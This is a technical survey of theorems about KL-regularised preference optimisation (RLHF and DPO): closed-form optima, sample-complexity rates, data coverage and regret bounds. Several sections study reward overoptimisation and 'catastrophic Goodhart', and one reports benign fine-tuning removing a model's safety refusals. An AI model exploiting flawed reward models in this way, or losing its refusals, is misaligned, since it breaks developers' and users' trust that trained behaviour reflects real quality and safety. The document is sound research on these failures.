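# Theoretical guarantees for regularised fine-tuning of preference-optimised language models

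## The training problem and the kinds of guarantee

Regularised fine-tuning trains a language model further on a new objective while penalising it for moving away from a fixed earlier model. Developers use it to make chatbots answer in ways people prefer, and often use it again when they teach a finished chatbot something new. Theorems about regularised fine-tuning concern how much preference data it needs, whether good results on the training prompts carry over to other prompts, whether the optimiser reaches the intended solution, and how much of the model's earlier behaviour remains.

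Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x. Theorists call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the usual set-up treats the whole response as one action, which earns one reward and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit, and much of the theory is about problems of this kind. It poorly describes an agent that works through fifty rounds of tool calls, because each call can affect what the agent sees next.

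### From comparisons to an objective

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then they sample two responses to the same prompt from the SFT model and ask a person which is better. The two responses and the person's choice form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such choices are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

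To turn verdicts into numbers, most of this work adopts the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A response with reward 1 then beats a response with reward 0 in 73% of comparisons, and beats one with reward 0.5 in 62%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model also rules out a good deal. One reward function has to serve everybody who labels the data, and preferences cannot run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

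In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood. They then train the policy to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses from the trained policy. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref.

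Two arguments support the penalty. The first is that the reward model may be unreliable, because it was trained on only a tiny part of all possible responses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. The second argument applies even if the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that nobody wants a language model like that, however good the response is. The distinction matters for the theory because a better reward model addresses only the first argument.

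### The closed-form optimum

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one average:

J(π) = −β E[log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )].

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

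The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt is the unique maximiser. Korbak interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the most likely response has the lowest reward. The reference model's average reward is 0.2.

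| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | Value of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The optimal policy still gives the worst response about a third of the time at β = 0.5, but almost never at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used both values in practice, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so comparing bounds from two papers requires checking their reward scales first.

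Training a model to match the formula is difficult for two reasons. First, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which cannot be computed in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 responses of length 100. Second, the derivation allows any probability distribution, but a network of fixed architecture can represent only some of them. Many of the proofs need the assumption that the network can represent the ideal solution, which is called realisability.

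### How DPO follows

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round Z(x) by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley-Terry depends only on reward differences, so it cancels when the two are put together. What remains is a formula for human preferences with no reward model in it. Replace π_opt by the policy in training, write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, and ask for maximum likelihood. The loss for one preference pair is then

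−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

In the worked example with β = 0.1, the quantity β log(π_opt/π_ref) is about 0.23 for the third response and −0.77 for the first. The difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward and is consistent with the algebra.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rewriting loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for any reward, some policy expresses it up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. This result concerns what the loss can express, and it does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will lead to the right policy, since the loss contains only the responses in the data.

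### What a similarity regulariser compares

The penalty in the objective above, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. It is one of a family of terms that keep a model similar to a reference. The first difference among these terms is what they compare.

Most regularisers compare the output distributions of the trained and reference models. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's responses, and forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's. Forward KL therefore more strongly penalises dropping responses that the reference model often gives. If the reference model gives two responses probability one half each and training removes one of them, reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69, while forward KL is infinite. Chi-squared divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, more strongly penalises making rare responses common. If training raises a response's probability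 from one in a million to nearly one, reverse KL rises only to about 14, while chi-squared, as defined in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), reaches about half a million.

Theory usually treats these divergences as exact quantities, but training code estimates them from sampled responses. A common practice is to clip each sampled log ratio at a threshold so that rare extreme values do not destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse this practice in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. The clipped penalty is no longer the KL divergence, and more data does not remove the difference.

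Other regularisers act only on chosen tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL term to ordinary fine-tuning at the tokens that matter for safety, leaving the rest of the response freer to change. A third approach compares weights rather than outputs, most simply through the squared distance between the new and old parameters. This takes little compute and needs no prompts, but equal distances in weight space can produce very different changes in behaviour.

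Lambert also describes terms that tie the model to data instead of to a reference model. One raises the likelihood of the preferred responses during DPO. Another, from the 2022 InstructGPT recipe, continues to train the model on some ordinary pretraining text.

### Coverage

Preference data can teach a reward model only about responses that somebody sampled. If the final policy favours responses that the data-collecting model almost never produced, their rewards are largely guesswork. Coverage measures this. Huang and colleagues use the coefficient

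C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the average runs over the responses of π, the policy under judgement, and π_ref collected the data. The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows as π moves to responses that are rare in the data. In the worked example it is 1.9 for the optimum at β = 0.5 and 9.7 for the optimum at β = 0.1, close to the maximum of 10 for a policy that always gives the third response.

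An important difference between guarantees for learning from fixed data is which policies need a small coefficient, meaning good coverage by the data. Some guarantees need it only for the policy they compare the result with (single-policy coverage). Guarantees for weaker algorithms need it for every policy in the class, including bad ones that training might move towards (all-policy coverage). All-policy coverage is hardly a credible assumption for a language model.

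Even the first is more demanding than a three-response example suggests, because the ratio multiplies across the tokens of a response. If each token contributed an independent factor of only 1.05, a response of 500 tokens would have a coefficient of about 40 billion. Zhao and colleagues instead define coverage through rewards. Their coefficient measures how far two candidate reward functions can differ on any single response when they nearly agree on average over the reference model's responses. Under the simplifying assumption that rewards are linear in d known features, a suitable data-collecting policy can reduce the square of that coefficient to the order of d, regardless of response length.

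### Two training situations

In preference optimisation itself, the reference is a supervised model, and training aims to improve on that model's behaviour, not to preserve it for its own sake. The model serves as an anchor because the preference data came from it and because it writes fluent text.

Later fine-tuning starts from a model that RLHF or DPO has already shaped, and the penalty keeps the new model close to that one. Lambert's account of current recipes shows that this is now common. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, applies supervised training on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Many companies also fine-tune a released chatbot on their own data. In these cases, the reference model already has trained behaviour that somebody wants to keep, such as refusing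 harmful requests.

The form of the ideal solution also depends on the later stage's objective. If that stage maximises a reward with a reverse KL penalty, the same closed form applies with the new reference. If it imitates example answers under a forward KL penalty of weight λ on the same prompts, the ideal solution is a weighted average of the example-answer distribution and the reference distribution. At λ = 3, the weights are one quarter for the new data and three quarters for the reference. The choice of prompts for the penalty matters too. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that measures forward KL from the aligned model on a set of alignment prompts separate from the new task.

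### Four kinds of guarantee

A suboptimality gap measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. On the penalised objective, the gap is J(π_opt) − J(π). The rewriting of J above shows that this equals β KL(π ‖ π_opt), averaged over prompts, and *PoEM* (2026) records the same identity. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 therefore means a KL divergence of 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, even with this small gap, the learned policy could differ from the optimum by as much as 22 percentage points in the probability of some set of responses.

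Papers differ in how they measure the gap. Zhao and colleagues use the penalised objective, while Huang and colleagues use plain expected reward relative to any chosen comparison policy. In the worked example, the optimum at β = 0.5 has a gap of zero under the penalised objective, but its expected reward is 0.49 below that of the policy that always gives the best response.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a policy's score on the finite set of training prompts and its average score over all prompts. Tang and colleagues use a broader version, in which the measured score comes from a learned reward and the true score from the actual reward, so the gap also includes errors in the reward model. A bound on this gap can be correct but vacuous, as when it allows an error of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, where no error can exceed 1.

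Convergence results concern whether the optimiser's gradient steps approach the best achievable value of the training objective, or at least a point where the gradient vanishes, and how many steps that takes. They treat the training data as fixed, so an optimiser can converge perfectly on ten prompts and still produce a policy that is poor on all others.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) relate these three by showing that the suboptimality gap is at most the sum of an optimisation error, a generalisation error and a concentration error. The concentration error is the difference between the best value on the sample and the best value overall. The decomposition requires only adding and subtracting the same quantities. It assumes that the true reward of every response is available during training, so it does not account for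 a faulty reward model.

It also does not account for retention. A retention guarantee limits how much of an earlier behaviour a later round of training can remove, and it has to be measured separately, usually on a set of prompts where the old behaviour matters. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a "safety alignment gap" for this and gives a theorem that bounds the gap on the original alignment data.

One guarantee can hold while another fails. Without any fine-tuning, the reference model in the worked example retains everything, and its score on a sample of prompts is an unbiased estimate of its true score, but at β = 0.5 it falls 0.14 short of the optimum. More troubling, a model can meet the other guarantees and still lose behaviour it should have retained. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on mathematics problems, with a KL penalty averaged over those same problems, the objective has the same value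 whether the final model refuses every harmful request or none, because it includes no harmful requests. The suboptimality gap, the generalisation gap and the optimisation error could all be zero even if the model no longer refused any harmful requests.

Real networks share their weights across prompts, so drift on some prompts tends to come with drift on others. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence on new-task prompts predicted the loss of old skills with an R² of 0.96. This divergence could therefore serve as a warning of skill loss, but the relationship is an empirical finding, and no theorem about the mathematics objective implies it.

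Models do lose refusals in practice. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the finding that training on mathematics problems breaks a model's safety behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an aligned model that complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning on benign data and 83% of them afterwards. Avoiding the training examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety reduced this to 54%.

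## How a KL penalty changes the amount of data needed

Halving the suboptimality gap of a learned policy usually takes four times as much data, but it can take only twice as much when the objective includes a KL penalty. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of ε usually takes about 1/ε² samples, but can take about 1/(βε) with a KL penalty of weight β. Theorists call the second a fast rate, and it comes from the shape of the penalised objective near its maximum.

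### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the reward model's estimate r̂ differs from the true reward r by an error Δ = r̂ − r, and the learned policy π̂ is the exact optimum for r̂. Then π̂ and π_opt both have the closed form, one with r̂ and the other with r. Dividing one by the other cancels the reference model:

log(π̂/π_opt) = Δ/β − log(Ẑ/Z).

Here Ẑ is the sum Z computed with r̂, and Ẑ/Z equals the average of exp(Δ/β) over the optimal policy's responses. Since the gap is β KL(π̂ ‖ π_opt), averaging over π̂ and multiplying by β gives

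gap = E_π̂[Δ] − β log E_opt[exp(Δ/β)].

Now let Δ be small compared with β. The learned policy favours the responses whose reward it overestimates, so the first term is about E_opt[Δ] + Var(Δ)/β. The second is about E_opt[Δ] + Var(Δ)/(2β). The averages cancel and leave

gap ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β),

with the variance taken over the optimal policy's responses. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt costs nothing, which is fortunate, because Bradley-Terry data cannot reveal it.

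In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.5, suppose the reward model overrates the third response by 0.1. The exact gap is 0.0024, and the approximation gives 0.0023. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the exact gap to a quarter, 0.0006.

With n labelled responses, a typical reward error is of order 1/√n. The gap scales with the square of this error divided by β, so it shrinks at the fast rate of 1/(βn). Without the penalty, the best policy under the estimated rewards puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimate. If that is the wrong response, the loss can be as large as the reward error, which is of order 1/√n.

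Earlier analyses of the penalised objective still gave a data requirement of order 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the starting point for most of the later work, show that this happened because those analyses used only the fact that π̂ scores at least as well as π_opt on the estimated objective. The resulting bound, E_π̂[Δ] − E_opt[Δ], is correct but first order in the error. Its advantage is that it does not need Δ to be small compared with β.

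### Where the saving begins

Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies, and the sample size is of order min(1/(βε), 1/ε²). The two expressions are equal at ε = β. For β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants:

| Target gap ε | 1/ε² | 1/(βε) | Saving from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 0.05 | 400 | 400 | none |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5-fold |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50-fold |

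A gap of ε corresponds to a KL divergence of ε/β from the optimal policy. The fast rate therefore helps only once the learned policy is within a divergence of about 1 of the optimal policy.

No algorithm can avoid this crossover. Zhao and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, some problem requires at least order log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) samples, provided β is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256. Here N is the covering number, the smallest number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate to within a small tolerance. They prove the same lower bound for preference pairs.

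### Collecting data in two stages

To reach the fast rate, the algorithm samples m responses from the reference model, has them scored, fits a reward model and computes the optimal policy for that reward model. It then samples n more responses from this intermediate policy, refits the reward model on all the data, and outputs the optimal policy for the refitted model.

The first stage has to make the reward error smaller than about β on every response. After that, the exponents r̂/β and r/β differ by at most 1, so the intermediate policy and the policies that matter in the proof give any response similar probabilities, within a factor of e⁴. The second stage thus collects its data in the right place. Up to the factor log N, the stages need

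m of order D²/β² and n of order 1/(βε),

where D is the reward-based coverage coefficient of the reference model. Coverage enters as a separate cost that does not grow as ε shrinks. Older bounds multiplied the whole sample size by a coverage term.

The first stage can still need more samples than the second. With D² = 100 and β = 0.05, the first stage needs on the order of 40,000 samples, while the second needs only about 2,000 for a gap of 0.01. The two stages need the same number of samples at a gap of 0.0005, which is far too small to measure in a chatbot. In theory, one intermediate round of data collection is enough, so annotators need not label new responses continuously while the model trains. This is perhaps more useful in practice than the rate.

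### Learning from a fixed dataset

Many developers have no second stage, only a fixed set of responses from the reference model. For this setting, the 2024 bounds required the data to cover every policy well. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that covering the optimal policy is enough.

Their algorithm is pessimistic: it fits a reward model, then subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are thin, so that with high probability each response's estimated reward never exceeds its true reward. The gap is at most 1/β times the average of Δ² under some policy partway between π_opt and π̂, and nobody knows in advance which responses that policy favours. But if Δ is never positive, moving from π_opt towards π̂ shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The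 average of Δ² is then highest at π_opt, so the data need to cover only that policy. The resulting sample size is of order D_opt² log N/(βε), where D_opt² is a version of D² averaged over the optimal policy's responses.

With a fixed dataset, coverage again multiplies the sample size, and a lower bound in the same paper shows that this is unavoidable. The lower bound measures coverage by C, the largest value of π_opt/π_ref on any response. If the coverage coefficient were 100 in both settings, with β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fixed dataset would need on the order of 200,000 samples. The two-stage method would need about 42,000, because it can collect new responses.

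The KL penalty limits how large C can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π_opt/π_ref is at most e^(1/β), regardless of response length. This limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05, so C is finite but can still be very large.

The upper and lower bounds of 2025 used different coverage coefficients and so did not quite match. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives matching bounds, up to logarithms, for the simplest case, where the learner keeps a separate reward estimate for each of S prompts and A responses. The best achievable gap is of order SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and of order √(SAC/n) when it is below. The switch comes where the gap equals β. Because SA is astronomically large for a language model, the result gives no usable sample size, but it does settle the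 form of the crossover between the two rates.

### Other divergences

The 2025 offline paper also covers penalties other than reverse KL, of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Chi-squared divergence belongs to this class, and its use in preference optimisation has its own theory. For these penalties the sample size is of order log N/(αβε), where α measures the curvature of f. It does not depend on coverage, and pessimism is not needed, because the penalty is strong enough to keep both the optimal and the learned policy near the data. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, changing the reference policy made a considerable difference under reverse KL until the sample was large. Under chi-squared the difference disappeared at a smaller sample size. These penalties need less data, but the objective they define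 is different from the reverse KL one.

Forward KL took longer to analyse. Its optimal policy is

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x)/(λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum gives the worst response a probability of 0.069, while the reverse KL optimum gives it 0.0003.

The best earlier bound for this objective was of order 1/ε². In May 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, proved a fast rate of order C D_opt² log N/(βε). The argument for reverse KL does not carry over, because the average squared error no longer has to peak at the optimal policy, even with a pessimistic reward. They replace it with an exact expression for the gap and, again using pessimism, show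 that the gap is at most

(2/β) E_opt[(π_opt/π_ref) Δ²].

Compared with reverse KL, the average contains an extra factor of π_opt/π_ref, which produces the additional C. It is unknown whether this C is necessary. The lower bound uses a uniform reference model, for which coverage is not a problem. The two-response case also shows that a weak penalty brings back the slow rate.

### Learning while deploying

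In online learning, regret is the sum of the suboptimality gaps of all the policies the learner uses over T rounds of sampling and feedback. Ordinary bandit algorithms have regret of order √T. With a KL penalty, the gap after t rounds can be of order 1/(βt), and summing this over t gives regret of order (log T)/β.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound without assuming anything about the reference model's coverage. Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has little data on, so that it tries them. The regret is of order d log(NT)/β, where d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a learner can fit all the earlier data and still predict new data badly. They credit Tiapkin and colleagues (2023) with an earlier 1/ε rate for learners that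 explore freely and are evaluated only on their final policy. They also extend the bound to tasks with H successive steps, where it grows by a factor of H², or 2,500 for an agent that makes fifty tool calls.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that the logarithm is unavoidable. With K possible responses, regret must be at least of order (K/β) log(β²T/K) when β is above √(K/T). Below that threshold, it must be of order √(KT), up to logarithms, which is the same order as without a penalty.

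Few developers add an exploration bonus when they train a chatbot. They fit a reward model, update the policy, sample from it and repeat. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that this simpler procedure can also have logarithmic regret, both under Bradley-Terry and under general preferences, which may be cyclic. The KL penalty keeps the policy random, so sampling from it explores without a bonus.

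The newest result shows how much this depends on β. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, any two policies the algorithm might use give a response probabilities within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other, so data from every earlier round says something about the current one. The regret is of order

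(e^(2/β)/β) · log T · log(NT).

At β = 1 the exponential factor in the bound is 7. At β = 0.1 it is 485 million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic number of rounds. An optimistic algorithm has a bound without this factor, but that bound depends on the eluder dimension instead. In a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, while the optimistic algorithm had lower regret once the penalty was weak enough. This agrees with the theory, but the simulation was a very easy test because it had only five candidate reward functions.

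### What the fast rate does not promise

All of these results measure success on the penalised objective. Someone who wants high true reward, and uses the penalty only as a training aid, does not get the fast rate. Let K be the KL divergence from the reference model to a policy with excellent reward. The penalised optimum can fall short of that policy's reward by as much as βK. Keeping the shortfall below ε requires β of about ε/K, which turns 1/(βε) into K/ε², the slow rate with a larger constant. The fast rate is therefore useful to those who want π_opt itself because β is exactly the weight they place on staying near the reference model.

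The theorems also assume realisability, meaning that the class of reward models contains the true reward, so Δ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If the best available reward model instead has an error with a standard deviation of 0.04, then at β = 0.05 the formula Var(Δ)/(2β) gives a gap of about 0.016, and no amount of data will reduce it to 0.01. The forward KL paper lists misspecified reward models among its open problems.

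The proofs also assume a planning oracle, a procedure that turns any estimated reward into its exact optimal policy. Whether gradient-based training can do this is a question about convergence. The proofs also require bounded rewards and a finite covering number N, and the bounds scale with log N. For a reward that is linear in d features, log N is about d log(1/ε). With 4,000 features and ε = 0.01, this is roughly 18,000, which raises the 2,000 samples in the table to 37 million, before accounting for coverage. Networks used as reward models have far more than 4,000 parameters.

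The theorems do not predict how much data a real model needs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues motivate their work by noting that developers have built strong open chatbots from fewer than 100,000 samples, far fewer than older applications of deep reinforcement learning used. The fast rate may be part of the reason. Another part is surely that the pretrained model already gives good answers to most prompts, and we cannot tell from the sample counts how much each contributes.

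### The price of comparisons

Most of the bounds above assume that someone scores each response directly. When the data are preference pairs instead, the 2024 bound gains a factor of e^B in both stages, where B is the range of the reward. This factor is about 2.7 when B = 1 and about 22,000 when B = 10.

The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. Against an equally good response, a response that improves by one unit of reward raises its win rate from 50% to 73%. Against a response five units worse, the same improvement raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. The annotator prefers the better response almost every time with or without the improvement, so these comparisons provide very little information about how good it is. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) approximate the error in the reward as the error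 in the preference probability divided by the slope of the logistic function, which shrinks like e^(−B).

Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the Bradley-Terry model sets their scale by how consistently people prefer one answer to another. If people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the rewards differ by 6.9, and e^6.9 is about 1,000. Questions with a single right answer, which matter a great deal to developers, are therefore the bad case.

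Chen and colleagues remove the exponential by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares the current policy's responses with those of a second policy, the sampler, which starts as the reference model. After each block of training, the newly trained policy becomes the sampler. Each block gains at least a constant amount of reward over its opponent, so after about B blocks the sampler is good enough for comparisons to be informative again. The algorithm also directs its exploration bonus at the probability of winning instead of the reward. The sample size is of order

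d B⁷ log N/ε²,

where d is now the number of features in a linear model of preferences.

This disproves a conjecture that exponential dependence might be unavoidable, but the new bound is no better as a guide to sample sizes in any ordinary case. B⁷ is larger than e^B until B reaches about 21.5, which corresponds to preference odds of two billion to one. At B = 10, the polynomial factor is ten million and the exponential one is 22,000. The bound also has the slow rate in ε, and the theorem concerns unpenalised reward, with β shrinking towards zero as the data grow.

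The idea behind it has more support. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO, drawing the second response from either the current policy or the original model. After two rounds, the win rates were almost the same, at about 87%. After three, the win rate was 91% using the current policy and 89% using the original model, which fits the claim that a model soon stops learning much from beating a weak opponent. The full algorithm had a length-corrected score of 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, compared with 36.1 for iterative DPO.

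Later work has not entirely removed this factor. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a larger bonus to comparisons unlike those already in the data, and prove a regret bound that adapts to how varied the comparisons are. In their theory, the bonus is still proportional to the inverse slope of the logistic function, which is about 22,000 when reward differences can reach 10. Their practical algorithm replaces this number with one estimated from typical past comparisons, so the version run on language models is not quite the one in the theorem.

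## Reward errors, data coverage and the choice of divergence

When a policy trains against a learned reward model, its true quality often rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. The fast rates of the previous section apply only while the reward error is small compared with β. Overoptimisation happens outside that range, when training steers the policy towards responses whose reward the model badly overestimates, usually because the preference data contain few similar ones. Developers rely on the KL penalty to prevent this, but several theorems show that it guarantees little.

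### Measurements of the decline

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every training step, so experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy reward models learn from its verdicts, and the policy trains against a proxy. With this arrangement, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning changes the gold reward by about

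d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the proxy and its dataset. By this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger policies gained less from the training, but they peaked at about the same divergence.

The study also found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same trade-off.

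DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its performance declines in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline.

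The most recent measurements also cover the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They used information theory to derive an upper limit on performance, proved that a procedure they constructed reaches it, and used the result to choose the form of their scaling law. The law fits their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99% and holds for both reweighting the policy and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

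### How much reward a KL budget can buy

The square root in these formulas has a theoretical explanation. Suppose the reward of the reference model's responses has light tails, in the sense that for some σ and every λ,

E_ref[exp(λ(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies the condition, and so does any reward between 0 and 1, with σ = 1/2. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that every policy then satisfies

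E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The closed form implies that no policy can score above β log Z on the penalised objective, so for any β the reward gain is at most β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp((r − E_ref[r])/β)]. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under π_ref with parameter σ, the second term is at most σ²/(2β), and choosing β = σ/√(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)) gives the bound σ√(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

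No training algorithm can beat the limit, because the argument does not depend on how the policy was trained. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the divergence. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.34 and gains 0.31 in reward, against a limit of 0.41. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16 and normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the limit is 1.92 and the actual gain is 1.77.

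The inequality gives an upper bound on the proxy reward, and also on the true reward if that has light tails too. An upper bound does not imply that the true reward rises at all. Mroueh obtains a tighter bound on the true reward by assuming that the proxy overestimates the responses of the truly optimal policy, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to that policy's KL divergence from the reference. The bound is then a square-root term minus a linear term, which resembles the measured rise and fall. But the growing overestimate causes most of the measured decline, and Mroueh assumes it without deriving it.

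### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty gives no protection against reward errors if extreme rewards are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

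The policy almost always copies the reference model but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous proxy reward. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. Raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. With a threshold of one million and a frequency of one in a million, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00003. If the tail probability were e^(−t) instead, raising the frequency of rewards above t to 1/t would produce a divergence of about 1, however high the threshold.

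Such a policy is useless if the extreme scores are errors. When the true reward has light tails and the KL divergence is near zero, the policy's true reward stays close to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A heavy tail in the scores also makes the sum Z infinite for every β, so the closed-form optimal policy does not exist.

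Kwa and colleagues' result for the opposite case, where the error X has light tails, is reassuring but narrow. If X is also independent of the true reward V, and V has light tails but no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This happens because exp((X + V)/β) in the closed form is a product of one factor for X and one for V, so training raises the true reward just as it would without any error.

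Even light-tailed reward errors can mislead selection if they depend on true quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy's errors have standard deviation 2 on responses within one unit of average quality, and the proxy makes no errors on other responses. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But selecting for ever higher proxy scores yields responses at most about one unit above average, because large errors on mediocre responses are far more common than excellent responses.

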